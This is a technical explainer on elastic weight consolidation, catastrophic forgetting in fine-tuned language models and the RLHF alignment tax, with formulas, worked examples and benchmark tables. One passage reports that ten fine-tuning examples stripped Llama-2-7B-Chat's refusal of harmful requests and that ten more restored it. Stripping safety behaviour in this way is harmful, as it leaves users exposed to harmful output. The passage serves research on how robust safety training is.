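# Elastic weight consolidation in language model fine-tuning and the alignment tax

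## What language models forget when they are fine-tuned

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers is called instruction tuning.

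Fine-tuning can make a language model lose abilities it gained in pretraining. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. It happens because old and new tasks share the same weights, and nothing in the new data helps preserve what the old tasks needed. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one proposed remedy. It adds a training penalty for moving the weights most important to the old tasks away from their old values.

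Discussions of elastic weight consolidation also mention several other tools. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and learns a small update to them, the product of two thin matrices. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. Developers can add it to training as a penalty to keep the new model's outputs close to the old one's. Experience replay mixes old training examples into the new training data.

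### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer or that a reward model, used in their place, scores highly. The alignment tax is the loss of abilities that such alignment training causes. Researchers usually measure it by how much the model's benchmark scores drop during RLHF.

The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. They trained a reward model to predict the contractors' rankings of model outputs, then used reinforcement learning to increase the fine-tuned model's predicted reward, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moved from its starting point. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters (weights), people preferred the result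 to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but its scores fell on several public benchmarks. The table gives results for that size, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
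| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results after Ouyang and colleagues mixed GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. They used eight pretraining examples for each training episode, which doubled the training time. This restored most of the lost performance. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.30 to 43.68 and came back only to 59.85. They wanted a low alignment tax because a high one gives people an incentive to use unaligned but more capable models.

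They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which takes less computation. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they raised the penalty to 100 times its default strength, but the benchmark scores still did not recover and the reward dropped significantly. That penalty compared the two models on answers to customers' prompts, which did not draw on the lost abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead applied a KL penalty to text resembling the pretraining data. Because outsiders rarely have a model's pretraining data, they had the model generate a substitute from an almost empty prompt. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, this penalty almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. The choice of text for the penalty seems to matter as much as its strength.

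### Luo and colleagues' forgetting score

Language models can lose abilities through ordinary fine-tuning as well as through RLHF. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in models fine-tuned on one task after another. The study did not test EWC or any other penalty on the weights, although writers often cite it in connection with EWC.

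They trained each model on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying a text, replying in an emotional dialogue, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing a headline under a constraint such as a required keyword. They mainly studied BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model, at 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. They also included BLOOM (the model before instruction tuning), two sizes of mT0 (which has a different architecture but similar instruction tuning), LLaMA-7b, and Alpaca-7b (LLaMA-7b tuned on 52,000 general instructions). After each task, they tested the model on abilities it was not being trained for: domain knowledge, with exam questions from the MMLU benchmark; reasoning, with six datasets; and reading comprehension, with school exams from the RACE dataset.

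Their forgetting score, FG, is the average relative drop from the starting score:

FG = (1/|E|) Σₑ (1/N) Σₘ (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀ × 100%

E is a set of tests, such as the four subject groups of MMLU, and e is one test in it. R₀ is the model's score on e before the new training, Rₘ is its score after the m-th task, and N is the number of tasks, here five.

BLOOMZ-7.1b's accuracy on domain knowledge fell from 33.08% to 25.61%, a loss of 7.47 points, or 22.6% of its initial accuracy. Its FG is only 18.37% because FG averages the relative loss over all five stages, and the model had lost less in the early ones. FG is therefore lower than the final loss whenever losses accumulate. The same model had an FG of 13.62% on reasoning and 26.75% on reading comprehension. On domain knowledge, the 3.7-billion-parameter mT0 model forgot more than BLOOMZ-3b, with an FG of 20.15% compared with 14.63%.

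General instruction tuning beforehand appeared to protect LLaMA from forgetting. On domain knowledge, LLaMA-7b had an FG of 34.57% and Alpaca-7b 18.14%, and on reasoning the gap was wider, at 31.33% against 7.56%. The BLOOM pair showed the opposite, with 13.54% for the untuned model and 18.37% for BLOOMZ, which had started higher, so the protective effect appeared in only one of the two pairs. A more direct test mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's general instruction examples into the five tasks. On the humanities part of MMLU, LLaMA-7b fell from 34.72% to 26.8% without the extra examples and to 30% with them, so they prevented about two fifths of the loss. This is replay only in a loose sense, since LLaMA had never trained on those examples.

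### Do larger models forget more?

The study's best-known result is that larger models forgot more. On domain knowledge, FG rose from 9.54% in the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.37% in the largest. This is likely because, as Luo and colleagues noticed, all the models finished close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions, so models that started with higher scores had more to lose.

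To correct accuracy for guessing, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. Under this assumption, a model with accuracy a knows a share (k·a − 1)/(k − 1) of the questions, or zero if this is negative. The last two columns below apply this correction to the BLOOMZ averages.

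| BLOOMZ size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FG | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1b | 27.19% | 23.84% | 9.54% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1.7b | 28.72% | 24.52% | 10.72% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 3b | 30.04% | 24.29% | 14.63% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 7.1b | 33.08% | 25.61% | 18.37% | 10.8% | 0.8% |

These numbers are rough, but they suggest that every size lost nearly all the knowledge the test could detect, and the smallest model had almost none to begin with. Reading comprehension, also with four options, is a better test because the scores stayed further above guessing. After the same correction, the smallest BLOOMZ lost about 81% of its above-guessing score and the largest about 66%. Only the reasoning results still give some support to Luo and colleagues' view that larger models forget more. FG roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest, though the largest also finished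 with the highest score. The reasoning datasets differ in their number of options, so no single correction fits them.

In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) also concluded that larger models forget more, but their evidence has a similar weakness. They took models tuned on Alpaca's instructions and trained them further on Open-Platypus, another instruction dataset. On MMLU, TinyLlama-1.1B went from 23.16% to 23.04%, both of which are about what guessing would score. Llama2-7B fell from 40.53% to 31.13% and Llama2-13B from 48.15% to 28.23%. The 13B model's loss is still larger than the 7B model's after correcting for guessing. But on the other three groups of tests (understanding, reasoning and exams), the 13B model lost a slightly smaller share of its score than the 7B model.

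Newer measurements do not agree either. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with the versions they came from. The training they studied was more varied than five narrow tasks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before this training and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number expected by chance. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models. The exception was heavy reasoning training on top of instruction tuning, where no single factor explained the results. By contrast, the experiments in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) covered a wider range of model sizes than Luo and colleagues' and more consistently showed greater forgetting in larger models. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari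 and Agrawal found that size made no difference to the trade-off between gaining new abilities and losing old ones, although larger models began with better general abilities.

Part of the disagreement may come from not separating a model's size from how much it was trained. Marek and colleagues varied the two separately by pretraining small models from scratch. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss (the same skill at predicting text), while models of the same size forgot more if they had been pretrained for longer. They attribute this to spare capacity, since a model that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, some with only 6 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains.

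### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because it has lost the knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two causes.

Researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about the same 100,000 people (Task 0), followed by questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had also lost the facts, they took copies from many points in its training, briefly retrained each on half of the Task 0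 questions and tested it on the other half. Because the halves did not overlap, this retraining could restore the model's ability to answer questions but could not supply the missing facts. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps of Task 1, and to 96% for the copy taken at the end.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They saw something similar in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 100% on a test of resistance to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, it scored 0%. Fine-tuning on another ten examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, brought the score back to about 99%.

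The result with invented biographies weakens any reading of FG as a measure of erased knowledge. Luo and colleagues did not try to recover the old scores, and much of LLaMA-7b's loss came during the first of the five tasks, which would fit a model that had forgotten how to answer more than it had forgotten facts. But the biography experiment, while clean, was unusually simple, and the last 4% was apparently a true loss. Spurious forgetting also matters to users, who get the wrong answer either way.

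*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) gives some support to this view. Joshi, Srebro and Malach tracked nine kinds of ability while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the damage was in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a reply that follows instructions, while scores on multiple-choice tests held comparatively steady. Luo and colleagues used multiple-choice tests for nearly all their measurements. *CapTrack* (2026) argues more broadly that most earlier studies evaluated only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

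The main finding of Joshi and colleagues is that forgetting depends on the training settings. They fine-tuned the same model on the same tool-use data with different learning rates (the size of each training step) and batch sizes (the number of examples per step). With the gentler setting, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-14B. Some forgetting remained when models were trained on bar-examination questions, where the best compromise for ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points on the questions but lost 9.9 points on old abilities. Lower learning rates can also slow training, since Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given result is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their training settings may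 have caused some of the forgetting they measured. Any remedy, including EWC, therefore needs to be compared with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require testing the old abilities. They tracked how far the weights moved during training, using three measures of distance, and found no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. All three measures treat every weight alike, whereas EWC assumes that some weights matter far more than others.

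## The EWC penalty and its cost with billions of parameters

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC for small networks that learn one task after another. A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so some setting that suits the new task probably lies close to the old weights. EWC steers training towards such a setting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, one per weight, which are stiffer for the weights that matter more to the old task. The full training loss is:

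L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, θ₀ denotes the reference weights (the model's weights just before the new training), and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. The penalty strength λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

### Deriving the penalty

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities and the training data as evidence about them. With A for the old data and B for the new, Bayes' rule gives:

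log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second is the old task's posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data, which serves as the prior for the new task. This step assumes only that the two datasets are independent once the weights are fixed. The posterior contains all the information the old data can contribute, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

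Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore replace it with a Gaussian centred on θ₀. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out what this requires. If θ₀ is a minimum of the old loss, the slope there is zero, and close to θ₀ the loss has the shape of a bowl:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀) + constant

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so EWC replaces H with N·F, where N is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. Huszár justifies this replacement by assuming that the network predicts the old data almost perfectly. In principle, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs.

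The last step keeps only the diagonal of F, which has one number per weight, and drops the entries that describe pairs of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also replaced N with an adjustable λ. If the new loss is an average over M examples instead of a sum, Bayes' rule implies that λ should be N/M. A model pretrained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) and fine-tuned on ten million would then have a λ of 100,000, although neighbouring tokens are far from independent. In practice, developers choose λ by trial and error.

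### Where a language model strains the assumptions

The EWC penalty assumes that the reference weights θ₀ are at a minimum of the pretraining loss. Pretraining usually ends when the computing budget runs out, while the loss is still slowly falling, so the slope at θ₀ is not quite zero and the penalty omits a linear term. The assumption is even less accurate in RLHF, where the reference weights normally come from instruction tuning and so are not at a minimum of the pretraining loss at all. The penalty's quadratic approximation also holds only near θ₀, and a weight with a small F can move far outside that region.

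Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. They added random noise to the weights of a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout and measured how its score changed. Noise that spared the weights with high F did less harm than noise spread evenly, so F does carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to F, did as much harm as the noise that spared the high-F weights.

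The diagonal approximation also ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the old loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², with its minimum at zero. Moving both weights by 1 raises the loss by 2, but the diagonal approximation gives a rise of 1. If the loss is ½(θ₁ − θ₂)² instead, the same move leaves the loss unchanged, but the approximation still gives a rise of 1. Storing the interactions is infeasible for a large model, since the full matrix for 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries. *FGGM* (2026), which uses Fisher information to choose which weights to train, makes the same point.

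F also has to be estimated from old-task data. For a pretrained model, the old task is an enormous corpus that few outsiders can obtain. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are usually enough, but it is harder to decide which ones to use. An F computed on encyclopaedia articles may do little to protect the weights that matter for writing code. Text generated by the model itself, which Marek and colleagues used for their KL penalty, is one possible substitute for the corpus.

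### An example with two weights

Suppose the old task's best weights are (0, 0) and the new task's are (1, 1). The old loss is ½(9θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²), so F = (9, 0.1), and the first weight matters ninety times as much as the second. The new loss is ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²], which has a curvature of 1 for both weights. For each weight, let a be the old optimum, b the new one and h the new task's curvature. EWC minimises ½h(θ − b)² + ½λF(θ − a)². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

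θ = (h·b + λF·a) / (h + λF)

Each weight ends at a weighted average of its old and new optimum. If h and F did not vary across weights, this would be the same as averaging the old and new models in a fixed proportion. With λ = 1, the first weight ends at 0.1 and the second at about 0.91. The table compares this result with those of a uniform weight penalty of the same mean strength, 4.55, and an EWC penalty with its two importance scores swapped.

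| Penalty | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 4.55 | 0 |
| Uniform | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.148 | 0.672 |
| EWC | (0.10, 0.91) | 0.086 | 0.409 |
| EWC with F swapped | (0.91, 0.10) | 3.72 | 0.409 |

The uniform penalty does worse on both tasks because it constrains the second weight, which the old task hardly needs, too much and the first too little. Retuning the penalty does not help, because matching EWC's loss of 0.409 on the new task means lowering its strength to about 1.77. The loss on the old task then rises to 0.59, almost seven times EWC's.

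The example favors EWC because the old loss is exactly quadratic, the weights do not interact, and F is exact. The result depends heavily on F. In the last row, where the scores are swapped, EWC protects the wrong weight and forgets far more than the uniform penalty does.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new version properly, while EWC let it do well on both old and new versions. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play up to 1 for human level. The agents learned several games with EWC, compared with a total score below 1 out of 10 without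 it, though they scored lower than ten separately trained networks. These agents also had other help, including a few weights reserved for each game and short-term replay within it.

### Estimating the importance scores

Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to weight i, taken over inputs x from the old data and outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities given x. Fᵢ is high if small changes to weight i alter those probabilities a lot.

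Many implementations compute the "empirical" Fisher, which uses the answer recorded in the data instead of one drawn from the model. For example, if a model with a single adjustable score gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9, the derivative is 0.1 in size for the correct answer and 0.9 for the wrong one. Averaging the squared derivative over the model's own answers gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, whereas using the recorded answer gives 0.01. Across many such questions, the two versions agree if the model is right 90% of the time. If it has memorised its training data and is right every time, the empirical version is nine times too small. On a question where the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1, the empirical version is 0.81, which is nine times too large. The empirical Fisher therefore gives more weight to examples that the model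 predicts badly.

A cruder shortcut squares the combined gradient of a whole batch instead of squaring each example's gradient (the list of derivatives for all the weights) separately. If two examples have derivatives of +1 and −1 for a weight, the squares average 1, but the derivatives sum to zero, so the shortcut would give the weight zero importance. Programmers use it because the software library PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient.

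The original EWC paper did not specify how to compute F and came without code. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), van de Ven compared the versions in use. One test split CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. The table shows each version's final accuracy at its best λ, averaged over 30 runs.

| How F was computed | Accuracy | Training time |
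|---|---|---|
| Every possible answer, all old examples | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Every possible answer, 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One answer drawn from the model | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Recorded answer (empirical) | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Recorded answer, squared by batch | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.53% | 627 s |

Every version of EWC beat plain training by about 14 points. The versions differed from each other by at most 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each figure, so the evidence that EWC helps is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the versions. On an easier test with handwritten digits, every version reached about 99%.

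Van de Ven recommends computing F exactly on fewer examples when computing time is limited. This is hard with a language model because an exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible next token at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text with 500 positions would need 50 million gradients. Sampling one token from the model at each position is the practical way to keep to the definition of F.

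### Why the penalty strength does not carry over

λ and F enter the loss only as the product λF. If one implementation produces F values 100 times smaller than another's, it needs a λ 100 times larger to give the same penalty. The scale of F depends on the choices just described, on whether the code sums or averages over examples, and on any later rescaling. The right λ also depends on the scale of the new task's loss.

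The best λ varies widely in practice. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a best λ of 10⁵ with the exact Fisher and 10⁷ with the empirical one, using the same model and images. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for their Atari agents. In van de Ven's test with handwritten digits, the batch shortcut matched the exact method's best accuracy but needed a λ several orders of magnitude larger. A λ copied from another paper may therefore make EWC look useless because the penalty is far too weak, or so strong that the model cannot learn. A failed trial of EWC is weak evidence against it unless the researchers searched a wide range of values.

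### The memory bill

In addition to each weight's current value, EWC stores its reference value and its importance, F. At two bytes per number, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB for the reference values and another 14 GB for F. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB for each, and the total of 280 GB would fill three and a half accelerator chips with 80 GB of memory apiece.

This is in addition to the memory that ordinary fine-tuning needs, which for the 7-billion-weight model is 14 GB for the weights, 14 GB for their gradients, and 28 to 56 GB for the records kept by Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. EWC therefore increases memory use by a third to a half, not counting the intermediate results of each training step. Two bytes may also be too few for F in some number formats. A gradient of 0.0001 has a square of 0.00000001, which the common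 16-bit format float16 rounds to zero. The bfloat16 format avoids this by giving up precision.

EWC adds little work per training step. The penalty's gradient is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ), which takes a few operations per weight, and the old model does not have to process any text. In RLHF with a KL penalty, developers already keep a frozen copy of the starting model to compare outputs. That copy can also serve as θ₀, so EWC would only require them to store F as well.

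Memory also grows with the number of tasks if each one gets its own penalty. Ten earlier tasks would need 280 GB for the 7-billion-weight model. Huszár showed that one penalty is enough, centred on the latest weights, with the importance scores of all earlier tasks added together. A single penalty is also more accurate, because training on the second task already held the weights near those of the first, so a separate penalty for the first task counts its data twice. This single-penalty form, known as online EWC, keeps the extra memory at 28 GB however many tasks there are. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses online EWC to fine-tune a language model on 100 tasks in a row.

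Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also reduce the influence of earlier tasks' scores by multiplying the running total by 0.9 before adding each new task's F. In single runs on images, any factor from 0.3 to 1 gave a final accuracy between 87.5% and 88.2%, while keeping only the latest task's F gave 86.6%.

### Reusing Adam's records

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which looks much like the Fisher information F. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this average can stand in for F, which would avoid a separate calculation. In their EWC experiments, calculating F took about 21 minutes, whereas loading Adam's average took less than a second.

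Besides using recorded answers, the record differs from F in two ways. First, Adam squares the average gradient of a batch, while F averages the squared gradients of individual examples. When the gradients of N examples point in unrelated directions, Adam's value is about N times smaller, so λ has to rise to compensate. Second, Adam averages over past training steps, roughly the last thousand with the usual setting, so the record partly describes weights the model no longer has.

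With λ rescaled, Adam's record came within about a percentage point of the ordinary F on three image tests. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, accuracy was 75.30% with Adam's record and 75.96% with the ordinary F. Without the rescaling, accuracy with Adam's record was only 61.53%. The largest of these networks had about 2 million weights, so the tests provide little evidence about EWC in models thousands of times larger. Li, Dangel and colleagues got good results with language models in other uses of F, such as merging several fine-tuned models into one.

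Using Adam's running averages of squared gradients to estimate the Fisher information saves time but not memory. Adam keeps updating these averages during the new training, so EWC needs a frozen copy of the old ones. Developers also seldom release them with their models. If a model has already been instruction-tuned, its final averages come mostly from the instruction data rather than the pretraining text, and the alignment tax comes from forgetting what the model learned from that text.

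### EWC with LoRA

LoRA's update to a weight matrix W₀ is the product AB, where A is tall and thin and B is short and wide. LoRA reduces the memory needed for gradients and for Adam's running averages. It also needs no separate reference copy of the weights, because the frozen W₀ is the reference.

The least computationally demanding way to add EWC is to compute importance scores for the entries of A and B and penalise each matrix separately. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a LoRA rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), this takes about 131,000 scores instead of 16.8 million. But the model's behaviour depends only on the product of A and B. In the simplest case, A and B are single numbers, and the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same model because both produce an update of 1. If both penalties have equal importance and are measured from zero, they add up to 1² + 1² = 2 for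 the first pair and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 for the second. They also add up to 25 for the pair (5, 0), which leaves the model unchanged because its product is zero.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. When A and B both change, a penalty on the product contains a term for their joint effect, and separate penalties lack it. Their method, EWC-LoRA, trains only A and B but applies the penalty to every entry of AB:

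L(A, B) = L_new(A, B) + (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (AB)ᵢⱼ²

After each task, the method adds AB to the frozen weights, updates the running F and starts a new A and B. It was compared with simpler versions on an image test, in which a pretrained vision model learned the classes of CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten. In the table, stability is the share of each task's best accuracy that remained at the end. Plasticity is the accuracy on each task just after learning it, relative to a model trained on that task alone.

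| Penalty | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% | 0 GB |
| F computed once in advance | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% | 1 GB |
| Separate penalties on A and B | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% | 4 GB |
| Penalty on the product (EWC-LoRA) | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% | 6 GB |

EWC-LoRA and separate penalties are almost equal in stability, so most of EWC-LoRA's lead comes from learning new tasks better. A penalty with the same F for every parameter reached 83.02%, practically the same as no penalty. It reduced forgetting but held back new learning by about as much, as the uniform penalty did for Kirkpatrick and colleagues.

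The poor result for an F computed in advance might not hold for pretrained abilities, because this test measures only how well the model remembers the image classes it has just learned. Computing F before fine-tuning is the natural choice for someone who wants to protect those abilities. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of everyday objects, EWC-LoRA reached 72.86%, below the 78.72% of a rival method called CL-LoRA. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also ran EWC-LoRA on text classification with two language models, where its average accuracy was higher than that of the other LoRA methods they tried.

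In EWC-LoRA, F still contains one score for every entry of each matrix that LoRA adapts. If LoRA adapts all the matrices of a 7-billion-weight model, F takes close to 14 GB, as it does in full fine-tuning. This is half the 28 GB that plain EWC adds, but it is a larger share of the total because LoRA otherwise uses much less memory than full fine-tuning.

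## Weight penalties and model averaging in RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared, on a single language model, many ways to reduce the alignment tax. Its main finding is that model averaging, which mixes the weights from before and after RLHF in a fixed proportion, did better than almost every other method, including penalties on the weights. Writers often cite the paper as 2023, the year of its first version, and link it to EWC, although it did not test EWC.

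### How the comparison worked

Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. Its pretraining data is public, so they could also test replay. They first instruction-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to get the reference weights θ₀. They then aligned it by rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best answer to each prompt. A full run had ten rounds. To test most of the remedies, they collected the best answers from such a run and trained on them again, starting from θ₀ and applying the remedy.

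They measured the tax as the drop from θ₀'s scores on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Reading and translation scores fell as the reward rose, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The graphs range from about 5 to 30 BLEU for translation and 11 to 18 F1 for reading, but cover only about a point and a half of accuracy for common sense, so the common-sense results are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

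| Remedy | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends RLHF sooner | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Penalises absolute distance from θ₀ | 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| L2 penalty | Penalises squared distance from θ₀ | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 |
| LoRA | Learns only a low-rank update | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises squared differences from the old model's outputs | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.1 |
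| Model averaging | Mixes θ₀ with the finished RLHF model | Ratios from 0 to 1 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text to the alignment data | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty | Subtracts KL divergence from the reward | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |

They tested the KL penalty separately, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a moving average of the weights over the course of training.

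### The trade-off between reward and old abilities

Every remedy preserved old abilities but reduced reward, so a single score is not enough to rank them. A very strong L2 penalty, for example, would prevent all forgetting, but only because the model would learn nothing. On a graph of reward against an old ability, each setting of a remedy gives one point, and the points for all its settings trace a curve. One remedy is better than another if it preserves more of the old ability at the same reward.

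By this standard, averaging beat nearly all the methods that do not need pretraining data. It can also produce the whole curve from one finished RLHF run, while a penalty needs a new training run for each strength, so its curve has only a few points.

Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common-sense questions and translation. Ouyang and colleagues had recovered most of InstructGPT's losses with replay, but they did not compare it with averaging. Lin and colleagues suggest that their replay sample was too small to cover every ability. At the largest setting it came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data. (The paper gives 0.03%, which matches the 400 million tokens of alignment data instead.)

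Under PPO, a larger KL penalty preserved more reading comprehension, but model averaging again gave the better trade-off. The penalty measured differences between the models' answers on alignment prompts, as in InstructGPT, so this result may not apply to a KL penalty on text that resembles the pretraining data. KL coefficients below 0.05 made training collapse before the model reached its highest reward.

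### Both weight penalties were uniform

With a minus sign before the penalty, the objective for the two weight penalties is to maximise:

E[r(x, a)] − λ Σᵢ |θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ|ᵖ

Here r(x, a) is the reward for answer a to prompt x, and p is 1 for the L1 penalty and 2 for the L2 penalty. The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away from θ₀. This looks like a notation error, because in the experiments the penalty was added to a training loss, where a plus sign is correct.

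Both penalties treat all weights as equally important. The L2 version is EWC with equal importance scores. The L1 version pulls each weight back with the same force however far it has moved, which tends to leave many weights unchanged and let a few move far. Lin and colleagues mention EWC only in their discussion of related work, as an earlier method that builds second derivatives into the penalty. They did not compute Fisher information, so their results do not show that Fisher weighting fails.

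The weak results of the uniform penalties are what one would expect from earlier work, since EWC clearly beat a uniform penalty in tests by Kirkpatrick and colleagues and by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues. The RLHF study also tested a narrow range of L2 strengths, spanning only a factor of ten.

The first version of the paper, *Speciality vs Generality* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), also did not test EWC, and it did not involve RLHF. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs, and the 1.3-billion-parameter language model Galactica on medical exam questions. They compared uniform L1 and L2 penalties, distillation, LoRA and model averaging. Averaging gave the best balance overall, though LoRA beat it where LoRA could learn the new task well.

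### When averaging and EWC agree

The formula for quadratic losses in the previous section shows how the two methods are related. Under EWC, the old value's share of each final weight is:

wᵢ = λFᵢ / (hᵢ + λFᵢ)

If the importance scores F are proportional to the new task's curvature h, so that Fᵢ = c·hᵢ for every weight, then h cancels and the old value's share is always λc / (1 + λc), which is plain model averaging. With λc = 0.25, for instance, every weight ends at 20% of its old value plus 80% of its new one. If F is not proportional to h, under EWC the ratio varies from weight to weight.

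If the weights do not interact and F is exact, no method can beat EWC on losses of this kind, because the EWC loss is the new loss plus λ times the old loss, up to a constant. Minimising that sum always gives a point on the best possible trade-off curve. Averaging reaches the curve only when F is proportional to h. In the earlier two-weight example, h was the same for both weights but F differed by a factor of 90, so averaging would have done no better than the uniform penalty.

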